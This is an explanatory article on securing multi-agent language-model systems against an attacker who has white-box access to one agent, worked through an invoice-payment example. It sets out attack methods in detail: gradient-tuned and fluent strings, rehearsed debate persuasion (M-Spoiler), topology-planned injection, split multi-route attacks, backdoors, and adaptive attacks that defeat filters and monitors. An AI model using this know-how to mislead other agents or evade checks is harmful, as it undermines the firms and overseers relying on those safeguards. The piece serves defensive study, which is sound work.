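# Defending multi-agent language-model systems when an attacker has white-box access to one agent

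## What can an attacker do with white-box access to one agent?

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act on its output, for instance by opening files, running other programs or sending messages. A multi-agent system is a set of such agents working on a common task. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of 197 works on the security of these systems, defines them as having at least two participants that can be addressed separately, where what one produces can influence another through a message, a shared memory, a joint vote or a task handed over. The number of models doesn't matter, so four agents running on the same model count if they exchange messages, but one agent that samples ten answers and keeps the best does not.

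Agents working in a group have a weakness that a lone agent does not, because each builds on what the others send. An attacker with white-box access to one agent can therefore try to steer the others through it. Proposed defences include mixing different models, monitoring the agents' messages, isolating agents from one another, and counting votes in ways that discount outliers.

A firm might use four agents to decide whether to pay incoming invoices. A coordinator receives each invoice, assigns subtasks to three specialists and combines their answers. The reader extracts the amount, date and bank account; the analyst checks the sums; and the checker compares the payment with company policy. The analyst and the checker work from the reader's extract and never see the invoice. Each specialist votes to pay or hold, and the coordinator calls the payment tool if at least two vote to pay. The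 specialists also share a memory file on every supplier. The coordinator, the analyst and the checker run on commercial models behind an interface that returns only text. The reader runs on a small model whose weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) anybody can download. A firm might plausibly mix models this way to save money. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe small models as increasingly attractive for specialised agent work, with larger models reserved for harder tasks.

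In this system, the reader agent is compromised. The other three agents are honest in the sense that the attacker does not control them, but they may still be misled.

### Four powers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the target model. The attacker has its architecture and weights, can observe its internal states and can calculate gradients. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Other definitions of white-box access are broader. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of the training data and, for adaptive attacks, of the defences. Mia and colleagues refer to access to "model internals or defense information", so someone who has read about the defence without having access to the weights would qualify. Nasr and colleagues' narrower definition is the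 most useful for a multi-agent system, because the attacker may know one model completely and the others hardly at all.

NIST also distinguishes what an attacker knows from what an attacker controls. For one agent in a group, this gives four possible powers, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

Being able to read the weights and prompts looks like the weakest form of access. The attacker has the reader's model, and perhaps its system prompt (the standing instructions that the firm places before every task), but cannot change the copy that the firm runs. The attacker can run the same model privately, test any number of invoices and send the firm only the one that works. Query limits and alarms triggered by repeated failures don't stop this testing, and the firm can no longer rely on the system prompt being secret. The attacker still needs a way to get the invoice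 to the reader, which NIST lists as a separate capability called "resource control".

An attacker who has the weights can also search for effective inputs more exactly. A model turns text into numbers, passes them through its layers and computes a probability for every possible continuation. For an input *x* and an output *y* that the attacker wants, such as the verdict "pay", this probability is *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights. Anyone who has *θ* can calculate the gradient of this probability with respect to the input, which gives how much a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower the probability of *y*. A gradient-tuned input is one that an attacker has shaped using these gradients so that the model produces *y*. It need not make sense to a person or contain any argument that another agent could weigh and reject, because it exploits accidental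 details of one model's computation. For the same reason, it may not work on a different model. An input that does is said to transfer, and M-Spoiler, an attack on debating agents by someone who knows only one of them, depends on transfer.

Gradients are less useful for attacking text than for attacking images. An image consists of continuous values, and NIST notes that gradient methods apply to it directly. Text consists of discrete words, and small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work on the text itself. Against RPO, a defence that adds an automatically optimised protective prompt, their gradient method succeeded in 96% of attempts, and a reinforcement-learning method that needs no gradients from the target succeeded in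 98%. While agents communicate in text, at least, open weights may well help an attacker more by allowing private rehearsal than by providing gradients. Gradients may matter more when agents exchange hidden states or KV caches (the stored record of what a model has already processed), because these consist of continuous values.

An attacker who controls what the reader says does not need to trick it, so the reader's safety training and input filters offer no protection. Authenticating the sender does not help either, because a digital signature proves only that a message came from the reader, which is true of the attacker's messages. Any remaining protection has to come from the receiving side, through the checks receivers make, the way the coordinator counts verdicts, and limits on what a message from the reader can trigger.

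An attacker who can alter the reader's weights or hidden states can do more. A supplier can build in a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular word or phrase appears, so tests before deployment find nothing. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning by the user and additional safety training. Tampering also threatens defences that monitor the reader's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These defences work only if the numbers are genuine and still mean what they meant when the monitor was calibrated, and neither can be assumed if the attacker runs the machine.

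Finally, the attacker may know the system's topology (which agents can send messages to which), the agents' roles and the aggregation rule that turns several verdicts into one. This knowledge gives no access by itself, but it makes the attacker's other powers more useful. For example, an attacker who knows that the analyst and the checker work from the reader's extract can see that one false extract can win all three votes, two of them from honest agents. The firm's two-out-of-three rule, which is meant to protect against one bad specialist, would then fail. If the analyst and the checker each had to compare the extract with the original invoice, they could outvote the reader on a false extract, and the firm would not need to keep that rule or the layout secret.

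### How an attacker comes by the access

The most direct way to get white-box access is to download a model with open weights. Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights or to host the model and sell access to it, and NIST points out that this choice determines what attackers can do with the model. Downloading the weights gives an attacker control over a copy but doesn't change the firm's own reader agent.

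Another party may also have supplied the agent. NIST says developers commonly build on third-party models, and lists maliciously constructed models among the resulting risks. The firm might buy its reader ready-made, or connect it to somebody else's tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent cannot tell this server from an honest one, and the server extracts sensitive data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. In another of Chu's cases, an attacker compromises one sub-agent in a company's pipeline and exploits the trust between agents to take over the whole network. An attacker could also break into the machine that runs the reader through ordinary hacking, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

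These routes do not yield the same powers.

| Route to the reader | Read its weights | Control its messages | Alter its model | Know the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download of the published model | Yes | Only through inputs that succeed | No, only a copy | No |
| Supply of the model or agent | Yes | Yes if the supplier also runs it; otherwise through a backdoor | Yes, before delivery | In part, if its tasks are visible to the supplier |
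| Break-in at its server | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, from the traffic |

Yang and colleagues warn that a vulnerability demonstrated in a benchmark is not necessarily common in deployed systems.

### How to read a claim about security

Of the 197 works in the systematization, 115 had passed peer review or gathered ten citations by the cutoff, and the other 82 were included mainly to mark emerging questions. To make the works comparable, Yang and colleagues first sort attackers by where they start. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as the invoice. A user-level adversary acts through an authorised user interface. A member adversary controls one or more agents, and an infrastructure adversary controls a shared component such as the coordinator, the memory store, the message router or the monitoring software.

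An attacker in any of the four positions can have white-box access. Somebody who downloads the reader agent's model and mails the firm a tampered invoice is an external adversary with white-box knowledge. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) studies member adversaries that don't need access to the weights, because they are agents following a malicious system prompt. A defence that does well against such agents has been tested against an attacker who can control messages, but not against one who can tune inputs. Yang and colleagues say that an attacker's position does not determine its capabilities, and they ask researchers to state what the attacker can change, how many agents it holds and for how long.

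They then ask what the interaction between agents contributed to the failure. Suppose a sentence hidden in an invoice causes the reader to extract the wrong account. If the same sentence would cause the same error in that model working alone, the weakness is inherited, and a better reader would fix it. If the wrong account then enters the shared supplier file and corrupts next month's payments as well, interaction has amplified the weakness. A third kind of failure appears only through combination, as when two invoices each contain a harmless fragment and the coordinator joins them into an instruction. A fourth kind, such as two specialists colluding to swing a vote, cannot occur in a single agent. The test for the first three is to remove the link between the agents and see whether the failure stays, shrinks or disappears. Removing the link would make collusion impossible to study, so that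 comparison has to keep the relation between the agents and vary something about it.

Yang and colleagues propose describing a defence in five parts, which can be illustrated with a filter that screens the reader's messages to the coordinator. Its path target, the route of influence it should break, is that one channel, which leaves the supplier file open. Its observation is the text of the messages, without the activations behind them, and its intervention is to block a message before delivery. Its trust boundary, the set of components that must remain uncompromised for the defence to work, contains the filter itself, the coordinator and the software that carries the messages. Recovery is what the defence can still repair after it has failed. This filter can repair nothing, so a false account that reached the supplier file last week would stay there. Yang and colleagues find less direct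 evaluation of recovery than of prevention and containment in the literature they survey. They also stress that blocking one segment of a path does not close the path while another route remains open.

Chu makes a stronger claim about observation and states it as a theorem. It divides agent software into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and holds that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. The theorem covers only attacks localised at one layer. A false account number that travels from memory into a message and then into a payment leaves traces at several layers, and a control at any of them might catch it. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a single filter than to give up on filters altogether.

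### What the evaluations leave out

Yang and colleagues audited each of the 44 works, out of the 197, whose main contribution is security evaluation. Forty-two test an attack or a failure, and 16 of those also test a defence. Twenty-one examine a weakness that a single agent could also have, but only six of them run a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds in a group, but not whether the group made it worse. Thirty-six works study effects that have no single-agent counterpart (a work can fall into both categories), and 12 of these vary the relation they study. Forty-two of the 44 keep the system's membership fixed, so there is almost no evidence on systems that agents can join and leave.

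Two gaps in reporting matter especially for white-box attacks. Only 32 of the 44 works give information about the models they used, which readers need to judge whether an attack transferred to a model similar to the one it was tuned on or to an unrelated one. Only 18 give the exact number of agents, so for the rest readers can't work out what share of the group the attacker controlled.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Thirteen works in the audit compute one, but they define it differently. Suppose an attacker sends the firm 100 tampered invoices. The reader extracts the false account from 90, the analyst accepts it in 50 cases, and the firm pays 10. The attack success rate could correctly be reported as 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on how the goal is defined. Yang and colleagues therefore ask authors to name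 the unit (per agent, per message or per run) and advise against comparing rates whose definitions differ. They also ask for stage-by-stage figures where an attack spreads, because the 10% alone does not show whether the attack was stopped at the reader or at the vote.

A low rate at the end of the chain can also mislead because it can miss harm done at earlier steps. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks against agents on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and looked at intermediate steps as well as final responses. Some defences successfully filtered the final response while planning, memory and tool use remained unsafe. In the invoice system, the coordinator could correctly answer "hold" after the reader had already written the attacker's account into the supplier file.

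### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Security engineers routinely assume that the attacker knows how the system works, an assumption Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Language-model researchers have often dropped this assumption and tested defences on fixed collections of old attacks.

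That procedure measures only how much of a fixed collection of inputs the defence stops. An attacker who knows the defence has no reason to draw from that collection and needs to find only one harmful input that the defence lets through. White-box access makes this search easier. If the firm's input filter is public, as many are, the attacker can run the reader and filter together on their own machine and send an input only after it defeats both.

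Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, had held the static attacks of a standard benchmark to success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks exceeded 95% against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls recur. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of the method, so most of the weakness did not depend on the attacker knowing the defence.

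These experiments tested single models and single agents, each defence was tested differently, and the attackers had ample computing power, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences or applied to a group. In a group, other agents might notice what a filter missed. Early evidence from groups is similar, however. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors that help against conspicuous malicious agents lose most of that benefit once the attacker writes messages to resemble honest ones.

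A defence can be valuable without stopping every attack. NIST justifies white-box analysis as a test of the worst case but calls black-box attacks the most practical, and Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors block some unsophisticated attackers. A defence that survives a well-equipped white-box attacker who knows the defence should also survive a weaker attacker with the same reach, but surviving the weaker attacker is no evidence that it would survive the stronger one.

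The word "adaptive" needs as much scrutiny as "white-box". *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker up to ten rounds of black-box queries to the defended agent, whereas an attacker with a private copy can run unlimited trials. *AgentShield* (2026), a defence that plants fake tools and treats any use of them as a sign of compromise, was tested more thoroughly than most, against attackers with three levels of knowledge: that some defence exists, the names of the fake tools, and everything about the defence. In 1,728 runs with 48 purpose-built attacks on four models, no attack evaded detection on a commercial model. Seven did on open-source models, which the developers attribute to two gaps they consider fixable. The tests did not include gradient-tuned inputs, and the agents worked alone, so the results largely do not cover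 attacks on the firm's reader, whose weights are published.

Some defences weaken less than others when the attacker knows how they work. *AgentSys* (2026) isolates worker agents that handle untrusted content and lets them return only structured data in a fixed format. Attackers who knew this, including an automated one that refined its attempts after each failure, had limited success, because knowing the format does not let an attacker pass anything more through it. The attackers in that test worked from outside, through the content that the workers processed. If an attacker controls a worker itself, the format still keeps instructions out of the coordinator's input, but the worker can return false data that fits the format, such as a wrong account number.

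## How far does an attack tuned on one agent carry into the group?

Suppose the firm changes its procedure so that the reader, the analyst and the checker all see each invoice and discuss it before they vote. An invoice tuned on the reader's model may make the reader answer "pay" but fail to transfer to the other two agents' models. The analyst and the checker will then probably object, and the attack works only if the reader keeps its answer and at least one of the others switches to "pay".

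*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-Spoiler, an attack in which the attacker has the weights of one agent (the known agent), knows nothing about the others, and can add a string of text to the question the group discusses. The experiments cover nine open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama-2, two of Llama-3, and one each of Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Qwen2. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the percentages below are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would happen today.

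In the main task, the agents debate whether a request is harmful or safe, and the attacker wants them to call a harmful request safe. Liu and colleagues used 48 harmful requests and three random seeds. The attack succeeds when both agents in a pair, or a majority in a larger group, end up giving the attacker's answer.

### Rehearsing against a dissenter

The standard gradient method, GCG, optimizes an input for only the known agent's first turn, raising the probability that the agent gives the attacker's answer. Once another agent objects, the known agent responds to both the input and the objection, and the input may no longer produce that answer. In one debate that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the known agent struggled to defend its verdict and its partner easily swayed it.

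M-Spoiler looks for an input that keeps *p*(*y* | *x*, *o*, *θ*) high as well. The attacker can't collect objections from agents they don't know, so they privately simulate a debate in which a second copy of the known model stands in for those agents and is instructed to disagree. Objections to a verdict are much alike, which is presumably why the simulation helps against partners that the attacker has never seen. If the known agent repeats its verdict whatever the partner replies, the partner can only keep disagreeing or give in, and many of these models give in.

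When Qwen2 was the known agent, rehearsal made the most difference with Llama-2 as the partner. The attack success rate rose from 25.7%, for a string that GCG had tuned on Qwen2 alone, to 57.6% with rehearsal. It rose from 72.9% to 96.5% with Llama-3 and from 15.3% to 20.1% with Mistral. With Vicuna the rates were 6.6% and 7.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Without an attack, the pair with Vicuna called 2.5% of the harmful requests safe, and the other three pairs called none safe.

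The known agent won these debates without good arguments. Liu and colleagues showed ten people 48 of the misleading responses. The participants agreed with almost none of the responses about harmful requests and with nearly 30% of those about whether two questions mean the same. A human reviewer reading the debate might therefore catch some attacks that the other agents miss, at least where the right answer is obvious to a person.

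### Mixing different models

Mixing models protects the group only if the honest agents resist both the string and the known agent's arguments, and their resistance varies greatly from pair to pair. The table lists M-Spoiler's percentage success rates for the six smaller models.

| Model the attacker knows | Partner: Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Vicuna | Qwen2 | Mistral | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
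| Llama-2 | 87.5 | 43.8 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3 | 15.2 | 100 | 5.8 | 20.1 | 30.1 | 6.4 |
| Vicuna | 56.5 | 63.2 | 79.8 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2 | 57.6 | 96.5 | 7.6 | 98.6 | 20.1 | 15.3 |
| Mistral | 78.5 | 97.2 | 13.2 | 61.8 | 100 | 27.1 |
| Guanaco | 70.8 | 75.2 | 8.3 | 52.1 | 20.8 | 97.9 |

When both agents run on the same model, the attack succeeds in about 80% to 100% of cases. Persuasion is hardly necessary, because two copies of a model compute the same probabilities from the same text, and an input that misleads one will usually mislead the other. For a pair of Qwen2 agents, GCG succeeded in 95.8% of cases without any rehearsal. If the firm ran all three specialists on the reader's open model, the attacker could win all three votes with a single search.

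For pairs of different models, the success rate ranges from 4% to 97% and depends on which model the attacker knows. An attacker who knows Qwen2 succeeds in 96.5% of cases when the partner is Llama-3, but one who knows Llama-3 succeeds in only 20.1% when the partner is Qwen2. A firm therefore can't judge how well a pair resists attack by how different its models are. It would have to test each pair, starting with those where the attacker knows the agent with public weights.

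Vicuna's score, the best of any partner in the table, may be weak evidence of good judgement, because all 48 requests were harmful and an agent that called everything harmful would have scored perfectly. Liu and colleagues also ran six other tasks with strings tuned on Qwen2, and Vicuna did much worse on most of them. The pair gave the attacker's answer in 87.5% of cases on film review sentiment, 75% on grammar, 75% on comparing two questions and 85.4% on abstract algebra. Without the attack, the pair gave the same wrong answers in 6% to 27% of cases, so the attack caused most of these errors but not all of them.

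The other two tasks fit no simple pattern. On textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the rate with Vicuna rose only from 32.5% to 37.5%. In school mathematics, the attacker tried to get the answer −1000, an absurd answer that no pair gave without an attack. Under attack, the pair with Vicuna gave it 19.7% of the time and a pair of Qwen2 agents 88.3%. Because results vary this much by task, the firm would learn little about attacks involving invoices from a test on harmful requests.

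A low success rate can also reflect a weak attack. When Liu and colleagues rehearsed for three rounds instead of two, the success rate rose from 20.1% to 47.9% with Mistral and from 7.6% to 17.7% with Vicuna, though it fell from 15.3% to 9.7% with Guanaco. A firm that had chosen Mistral as a second opinion because of the two-round figure would have overestimated its protection.

Larger partner models gave little protection against the attack. With Qwen2 as the known agent, M-Spoiler succeeded in 57.6% of cases when the partner was the smallest Llama-2 and in 60.4% when it was the largest, which has ten times as many parameters. The rate fell from 96.5% with the small Llama-3 to 89.6% with the large one.

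In all these figures, a pair that fails to agree counts as a failed attack. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the group's output deviated from the correct answer, and by that measure M-Spoiler succeeded in 95.1% of cases with Llama-2, 50% with Mistral and 21.5% with Vicuna. "Safe" is the only wrong answer to this question, so most of the additional cases were presumably deadlocks. A deadlock would stop a fraudulent payment, but it would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the firm's payments.

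### What if the attacker knows the other models?

A firm may gain little protection by hiding which models the analyst and the checker use. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker rehearse against the real Llama-2 instead of a second copy of Qwen2, success rose from 57.6% to 62.2%, which is within the variation between runs, so the attacker did not need to know the other model. However, M-Spoiler takes its gradients only from the known agent, and an attacker who tuned the string on both models at once might do better than 62.2%.

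In another test, the attacker knew none of the agents. Strings tuned on Qwen2 misled a pair of Llama-3 and Vicuna in 4.2% of cases, and a pair of Llama-3 and Guanaco in 6.3%. Strings from GCG never worked on either pair. This suggests that the string has little direct effect on other models and that the known agent's arguments are the main reason the group is misled. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Vicuna and Guanaco also resisted well when paired with Qwen2. Testing two Llama-3 agents would have been more informative, since Qwen2 persuaded Llama-3 so often.

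### Adding more agents

Liu and colleagues kept one Qwen2 agent known to the attacker and enlarged the group by adding either copies of Llama-3 or different models. In each round, every agent read another agent's response, chosen at random.

| Agents in total | Success with copies of Llama-3 | Success with different models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% | – |
| 3 | 64.6% | 64.6% (Llama-3, Llama-2); 37.3% (Llama-3, Guanaco); 7.1% (Guanaco, Vicuna) |
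| 4 | 54.9% | 14.6% (Vicuna, Llama-3, Llama-2) |
| 6 | 35.4% | 13.7% (all five other models) |
| 11 | 22.2% | – |
| 21 | 13.9% | – |
| 51 | 11.3% | – |
| 101 | 9.4% | – |

Adding copies clearly helps at first. The step from two agents to three may overstate or understate the benefit of size, because the rule also changes from unanimity to a majority. The rule stays the same from three agents onwards, and the rate still falls by more than half between three agents and eleven.

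The gains then become small. Going from 21 agents to 101 lowers the rate by only four and a half percentage points. Agents that erred independently would do far better. If each went wrong in 30% of cases, a majority would go wrong about 22% of the time in a group of three, 2.6% in a group of 21 and less than 0.01% in a group of 101. Copies of one model don't err independently, because they have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses.

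In the largest group, which has 101 agents, the attacker needs at least 50 copies of Llama-3 to answer wrongly to win a majority. Yet on average only one agent per round reads what Qwen2 wrote, so Qwen2 can hardly have persuaded 50 of them directly. It is more likely that the string occasionally misleads Llama-3 directly, despite the weak transfer in the tests without Qwen2, and that when it misleads one copy it misleads many.

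Choosing the right models lowered the attack's success rate more than adding agents did. The rate was 14.6% with four different models, compared with 54.9% for one Qwen2 agent and three copies of Llama-3. The trio of Qwen2, Guanaco and Vicuna had a lower rate than the group of 101 agents and cost far less to run. But the trio with Llama-3 and Llama-2 did no better than the trio with two copies of Llama-3, so using models with different names does not guarantee a lower rate.

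An attack can also succeed more often in a larger group. Liu and colleagues tuned strings on Llama-2 and tested them on a trio of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, then on 15 agents running on the same three models, with Llama-2 still a third of the group. Success rose from 57.5% to 72.5%. With GCG it rose from 52.5% to 57.5%, which may be chance. Success probably grew because the string misleads every copy of Llama-2, so five agents argue the attacker's case instead of one. A firm that multiplies all its agents equally would also keep each model's share constant. Liu and colleagues tested only this mixture, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

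The trio was easier to mislead than either pair in which Llama-2 was the known agent. Those pairs were misled at rates of 43.8% with Llama-3 and 13.9% with Vicuna. A Vicuna agent that keeps its original answer can block the attacker's answer in a pair but can be outvoted in a trio, so adding an agent may weaken the group if the rule for combining answers changes with the group's size.

The attacks in these experiments were always tuned against a single simulated dissenter, even when the group was larger. An attacker who expected ten other agents could simulate all ten. The rates therefore fell for an attacker who had not prepared for the defence.

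### Self-checking before the debate

One defence that is easy to add is to tell every agent to check its own answer before it joins the debate. Liu and colleagues call this introspection and tested it on pairs of agents that included Qwen2. M-Spoiler's success rate fell from 96.5% to 85.4% with Llama-3, from 20.1% to 12.5% with Mistral and from 57.6% to 54.2% with Llama-2, but it roughly doubled with Vicuna, from 7.6% to 15%.

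The check is weak because the known agent reviews its answer with the same weights that produced it, and the attacker's string is still part of the question. For a pair of Qwen2 agents, the rate fell only from 98.6% to 97.9%. Honest agents on other models have more to gain from reviewing their answers, which may explain the larger drops with Llama-3 and Mistral. An attacker who knew about the check could presumably include it in the rehearsal, as M-Spoiler already does with another agent's objection. Liu and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so even these modest gains are probably overstated.

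### Filtering improbable text

Gradient-tuned strings are often gibberish, so a perplexity filter tries to catch them by rejecting any input whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)), where the sum runs over all tokens. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that predicting each token was as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

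Liu and colleagues measured scores between about 5.6 and 320 for the original harmful requests and set the filter's threshold at 350. Most of the inputs that M-Spoiler produced with GCG scored above 6,000, so the filter would catch them without rejecting any original requests. But M-Spoiler can also use AutoDAN, which generates fluent text. Those inputs scored between 12 and 270, so the filter would let them all through.

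The effect of switching to fluent text depended on the partner model. With Qwen2 as the known agent, the AutoDAN version succeeded in 55.8% of cases with Llama-2 and 93.8% with Llama-3, almost the same as before. Its success rate rose to 35.4% with Guanaco but fell from 20.1% to 5.7% with Mistral. Liu and colleagues did not run the debates with the filter on, so these rates are for unfiltered debates, but the ranges leave little doubt about what the filter would have done.

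The firm would also have trouble setting its threshold. Liu and colleagues measured requests written in ordinary English, whereas an invoice is full of account numbers and product codes that no model can predict. A threshold low enough to catch gibberish might reject a fair number of genuine invoices.

### When the text has to survive retelling

In a debate, every agent sees the original question. In the firm's original arrangement, the analyst and the checker see only what the reader passes on, so a string that works on them directly would still have to work after the reader retells it. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack*, studied this harder case, in which one agent sees the attacker's input and the rest can receive it only through messages. The input has to make each agent repeat it, whatever else is in that agent's memory. Their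 gradient-based attack, GIGA, spread a string across large collections of models and got past a defence that rewords prompts, where existing methods often failed. *LLM-based Multi-Agents System Attack via Continuous Optimization with Discrete Efficient Search* continued this line of research in 2025.

Others have found it much harder to spread an attack this way. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report from a network of security researchers, describes pipelines that include summarising agents. The attack worked in very shallow systems, but its performance dropped once there were two or more layers, and intermediate agents often diluted or removed the string. The researchers called the systems "surprisingly robust". Summarising keeps a text's meaning but discards its wording, which disrupts a string that depends on exact tokens. It doesn't protect against M-Spoiler's indirect effect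 or a false account number, because the other agents receive those as ordinary content.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have had more safety training than those in the M-Spoiler experiments, but that training may not stop tuned inputs. Mia and colleagues conclude from their 2026 review and experiments that a model can reliably refuse plain harmful requests and still fail on requests an attacker has crafted. They also found that the same defence can do well on one model or attack and badly on another, much as in the table of pairs above.

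Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested groups of current models but gave the attacker more control. A coordinator sends each subtask to ten specialists, each running on a model drawn at random from six, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.8-27B. The attacker controls the responses of two of the ten. A language model writes these responses in fluent prose and revises them after trials on a private imitation of the system, so the attack needs no gradients.

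In the hardest setting, the attacker did not know the coordinator's model, how it combined the answers or what the honest specialists had written. When the coordinator summarised the ten responses, the attack still produced a wrong final answer in 61% of the news tasks, and the attacker's chosen answer in 49%, even with eight honest specialists running on a mixture of current models. A stricter rule for combining the answers worked much better. Wang and colleagues also tried ObliInjection, which uses white-box access to the coordinator's model, or five small open models when that access is unavailable. It did worse than the fluent responses in most settings, which fits Nasr and colleagues' doubts about gradient attacks on text.

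The attacker's private imitation used models from the same six as the real system, and the rules the attacker rehearsed against included the real one, so the 61% and 49% are not evidence of transfer to models the attacker has never tried. That advantage is realistic in the firm's case, because the analyst and the checker run on commercial models, and an attacker can buy access to the popular ones and rehearse against those too.

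## Does the shape of the network matter, and does keeping it secret help?

An attacker who rehearses on a private imitation of the firm's system has to know which agents exchange messages. Knowing this also helps the attacker choose which agent to approach first and find a route to an agent with a dangerous tool.

Suppose the firm adds two agents to its four. A records agent maintains the supplier file, and a payer becomes the only agent that can call the payment tool. Outsiders can still reach only the reader, so the attacker has to get something from the reader to the payer.

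### What a planned route is worth

In *Tipping the Dominos*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied TOMA, an attack in which the attacker knows the network's topology but has no access to any model, message or agent. The topology is often public because many agent frameworks are open source. The attacker can only place content on a web page or in a document that an exposed agent will read. In an example on the LangManus framework, only the browser agent reads the page. A supervisor then mistakes the planted text for a subtask, a planner schedules it and a file manager deletes a file.

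Liang and colleagues tested TOMA on three frameworks, five topologies and three models from 2024 and 2025, with 50 attempts per combination. The table shows success rates averaged over frameworks and models. Harmless detours include actions such as visiting an irrelevant page, and harmful actions include running a destructive command.

| Topology | Harmless detour | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
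| Star | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% |

The network's layout made a difference of 13 percentage points for harmful actions. The choice of model made a slightly larger difference, from 46% with GPT-4o to 62% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Planning the route mattered far more than either. When Liang and colleagues replaced the planned routes with random ones, the average success rate for harmful actions fell from 54% to 6%. But a chain offers only one route from end to end, so choosing at random should change nothing, yet the rate in chains fell from 49% to 5%. Perhaps the random routes ignored the real links. If so, the 6% is the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know the topology, rather than one who knows it and chooses badly.

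The safest layout may also depend on what the attacker knows. In another test, the compromised agent sent its instruction to as many agents as possible, without a planned route. Liang and colleagues measured how much of the instruction's meaning remained at the target agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.90 in the chain but 0.22 in the star, the layout most vulnerable to planned attacks.

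Their model of how contamination spreads offers an explanation. Each agent *i* has a taint *T*ᵢ between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated), which changes at every step according to

*T*ᵢ(*t*) = *T*ᵢ(*t*−1) + (1 − *T*ᵢ(*t*−1)) · *m*ᵖ,

where *m* is the average taint of the agents that send messages to *i*, and *p* is a number above 1 that weakens faint contamination. An agent in a chain listens to one sender, so if that sender is fully tainted, *m* is 1 and the taint passes on undiminished. If an agent has four senders and only one is tainted, *m* is 0.25, and with *p* = 1.4 the agent's taint rises by only 0.14. The clean messages drown out the tainted one. An attacker who knows the map can avoid this by wording the text for the particular agents along the route.

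### Splitting an attack across several routes

The attacker can use more than one route. *Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which each link carries a limited number of tokens per exchange, messages arrive in an unpredictable order and some links have a safety filter. The attacker wants a harmful answer from an agent that outsiders can't message directly. The attacker knows part of the network's layout, the token limits and roughly how likely each filter is to catch the attack. They also know what type of model the target runs on, so they can tune the attack text on their own copy of it.

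Khan and colleagues treat this as a flow problem, which standard software can solve. For a link from agent *u* to agent *v*, let *f*(*u*,*v*) be the number of the attacker's tokens on it, *F*(*u*,*v*) its limit and *G*(*u*,*v*) the risk of detection. The attacker sends as many tokens as the network allows, split across the links to minimise the total risk Σ *G*(*u*,*v*) *f*(*u*,*v*). No link may exceed its limit (0 ≤ *f* ≤ *F*), and every agent between the entry and the target must pass on as many tokens as it receives.

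The pieces also have to work in whatever order they arrive. Five pieces can arrive in 120 orders, so tuning them takes a lot of computation. The attack succeeded 56% of the time when Khan and colleagues sampled 64 orders at each tuning step, but 8% when they sampled 16. Irregular delays therefore give the system some protection, at least against an attacker with limited computing power.

On a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded against Mistral-7B in 81% of cases, Llama-2-7B in 73% and Llama-3.1-8B in 46%. GCG's success rates were 32%, 2% and 0%, respectively. Pieces tuned on one of three models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) still worked on another in 61% to 71% of cases, so mixing those models would have given little protection.

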